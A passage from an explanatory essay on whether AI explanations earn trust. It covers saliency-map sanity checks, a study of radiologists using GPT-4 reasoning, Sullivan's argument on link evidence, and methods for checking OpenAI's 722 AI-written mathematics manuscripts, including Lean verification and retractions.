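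The simple map above changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which measures the influence of patterns in one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the simple map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights did. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also hardly changed. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. The bird's outline is in the picture regardless of what the network does, but people like these maps because they show the bird so clearly.

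Some methods multiply the simple map by the brightness of each pixel, and these are easy to misjudge by eye. Consider a picture of four pixels and a model that just adds up weighted brightnesses, so that the simple map is the list of weights:

| Pixel | Brightness | Trained weight | Trained map | Random weight | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
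| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Both maps highlight pixels 2 and 3, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The signs are reversed, so a pixel that counts for the category in one model counts against it in the other. A viewer who sees only the size of each value would miss this. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect in a large network. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of a bird was still visible, but the signed ranking of the pixels bore almost no resemblance to the original.

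*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains one object, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper's experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's maps then focused on the relevant object and differed from the random network's maps, and even Guided Backpropagation passed the check.

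This makes the original test weaker evidence against particular methods, but looking right is still not enough reason to trust a map because, according to the reply, nobody knows what the correct map would be. A hospital that wants to use heat maps could run the test on its own X-rays. If maps from a randomised copy of the model look the same to its radiologists, they can't be learning much about the model from the maps.

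### Explanations from a language model

Doctors can now get explanations in sentences, which are easier to check than coloured patches. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. The researchers left in all the model's mistakes.

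| Format of the advice | Advice was correct | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Followed the advice when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the effect of the step-by-step reasoning was clearly distinguishable from zero, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column offers little support for this conclusion, since radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with or without the reasoning. The reasoning at least did not mislead them, which was a real risk because language models can write persuasive arguments for false conclusions.

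Part of the gain must have come from better advice. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so a radiologist who copied every answer would have scored five points higher with the step-by-step format than with the bare diagnosis. To see whether the format also helped in other ways, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. There, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. They point out that this excludes the cases where the model's help made the most difference, and the format still did better in another analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice. The experiment had only 20 cases, four of which the step-by-step advice got wrong, so it is too small to settle whether the format helps beyond improving the advice.

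The ranked list did worst, although it was meant to encourage doctors to consider several diagnoses, as they are trained to do. A list of five options may look thorough and so make the first one more believable.

### When explanations help

The evidence for explanations is better in some settings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rates eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 non-experts each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that would have led to a different result, scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than the others. In another, a model's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps brought it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not reliable.

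Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians made better decisions with explained advice, but the researchers acknowledge that they tested only correct advice. In such a study, an explanation that made people agree with any advice would appear to work well. A good explanation should make people more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice, so an experiment has to include both, as those by Jabbour and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues did.

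Explanations should help most when the reader can check them against something other than the model. A radiologist can look at the scan to see whether the shadow mentioned in the third step is there. CK can check whether she has lived at her address for only one year. Few doctors could check a heat map this way, because they don't know which parts of the image a sound model should use, and it might use parts that doctors ignore.

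### Evidence that links a model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that people worry too much about seeing inside models. In "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022), she argues that using a model to understand something in the world, such as a disease, requires evidence that the patterns the model uses are connected to the thing itself. She calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and says it limits our understanding more than the model's complexity does.

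She starts with an old and simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Simulated residents move house if too few of their neighbours are like them, and sharply divided districts appear even when everyone would tolerate a mixed district. We can learn from this model without knowing how somebody programmed it. But we can't learn from the program, however closely we read it, whether real cities became segregated in this way. For that, we need evidence about real residents and their reasons for moving.

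Sullivan then compares neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. Doctors have extensive evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can contribute to their understanding. Another is supposed to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There is no comparable evidence that faces reveal orientation, and examining the network's inner workings would not supply it. The network could be relying on grooming or the style of the photographs.

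By her argument, doctors in the X-ray experiment needed evidence about whether the biased model's predictions tracked pneumonia more than they needed a better picture of its workings. The heat maps could not provide that evidence. A test on young patients with pneumonia and old patients without it would have quickly exposed the model's bias.

But somebody has to think of that test. The evidence that shadows on the lungs indicate pneumonia is excellent, but it doesn't apply to a model that reads bones, and a hospital could easily assume that it applies to any model that reads chest X-rays. To know which link needs evidence, we sometimes have to know roughly what the model uses, and we can learn that from a trace or a heat map. Sullivan accepts some of this, since she allows that a model can't give us understanding if it is opaque even at the most general level. Her argument is strongest against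 the demand for more detail than that.

Link evidence is also about a model in general, but a patient wants to know whether this particular output is right. A model that is right 90% of the time will be wrong about some patients.

### Checking 722 mathematics manuscripts

In mathematics, people can check a single output thoroughly without knowing anything about the system that produced it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 problems. No journal had reviewed them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model produced them in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro.

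A simple first check is to look up the sources. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them as open, replied that "open" there only means he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder reports in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. The solutions were fine, but a literature search was enough to show that the problems had already been solved.

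A reader can also test a claim on examples. If a theorem is supposed to hold for all whole numbers, a computer can try the first million, and one failure refutes it. Another test is to remove an assumption, which is like changing the customer's address and recalculating her score. Mathematicians often know that a theorem is false without one of its assumptions, so they can delete that assumption and read the proof again. If every step still seems to work, at least one of the steps must be wrong.

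The model's track record is harder to use. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. For example, x² − 1 = 0 has two real solutions but x² + 1 = 0 has none, so a wrong sign can invalidate a proof that needs a real solution to exist. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

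The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) understate the error rate, because the 14 revised manuscripts also had problems and OpenAI released many of the others without fully verifying them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he says he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help others judge how much to trust the next result. A list of failures would be most informative if it separated the problems on which the model gave up from those on which it produced a wrong proof, since only a wrong proof can mislead a reader.

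The strongest check is formal proof. In the programming language Lean, every step of a proof follows fixed rules, so a computer can verify the whole proof. A reader then doesn't have to trust the model or follow the argument. All ten results in OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with a Lean proof. In October, only about 42% of the main results did. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

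Even a proof that passes Lean needs interpreting. Lean checks the proof of the statement in the code, but a person has to confirm that the paper makes the same statement. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, finds that the written solution and the Lean proof don't match. For example, one estimate in OpenAI's paper is stronger than the one in the code.

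Such a difference can matter. Suppose a paper claims that some quantity is at most 2, the code proves only that it is at most 3, and the paper's next step requires it to be below 2.5. The code may still correctly prove the final theorem by a different route, but it doesn't support the paper's argument. In OpenAI's case, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper to learn how the solution works could still be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

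A certificate of correctness can give a reader conclusive grounds to believe a theorem without explaining why it is true. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants to use the result, but many mathematicians want to know why. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than he was used to.

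A proof cannot establish how the model found it. OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The proof would be equally valid in either case, so settling the dispute would require records of what the model was given and what it did.
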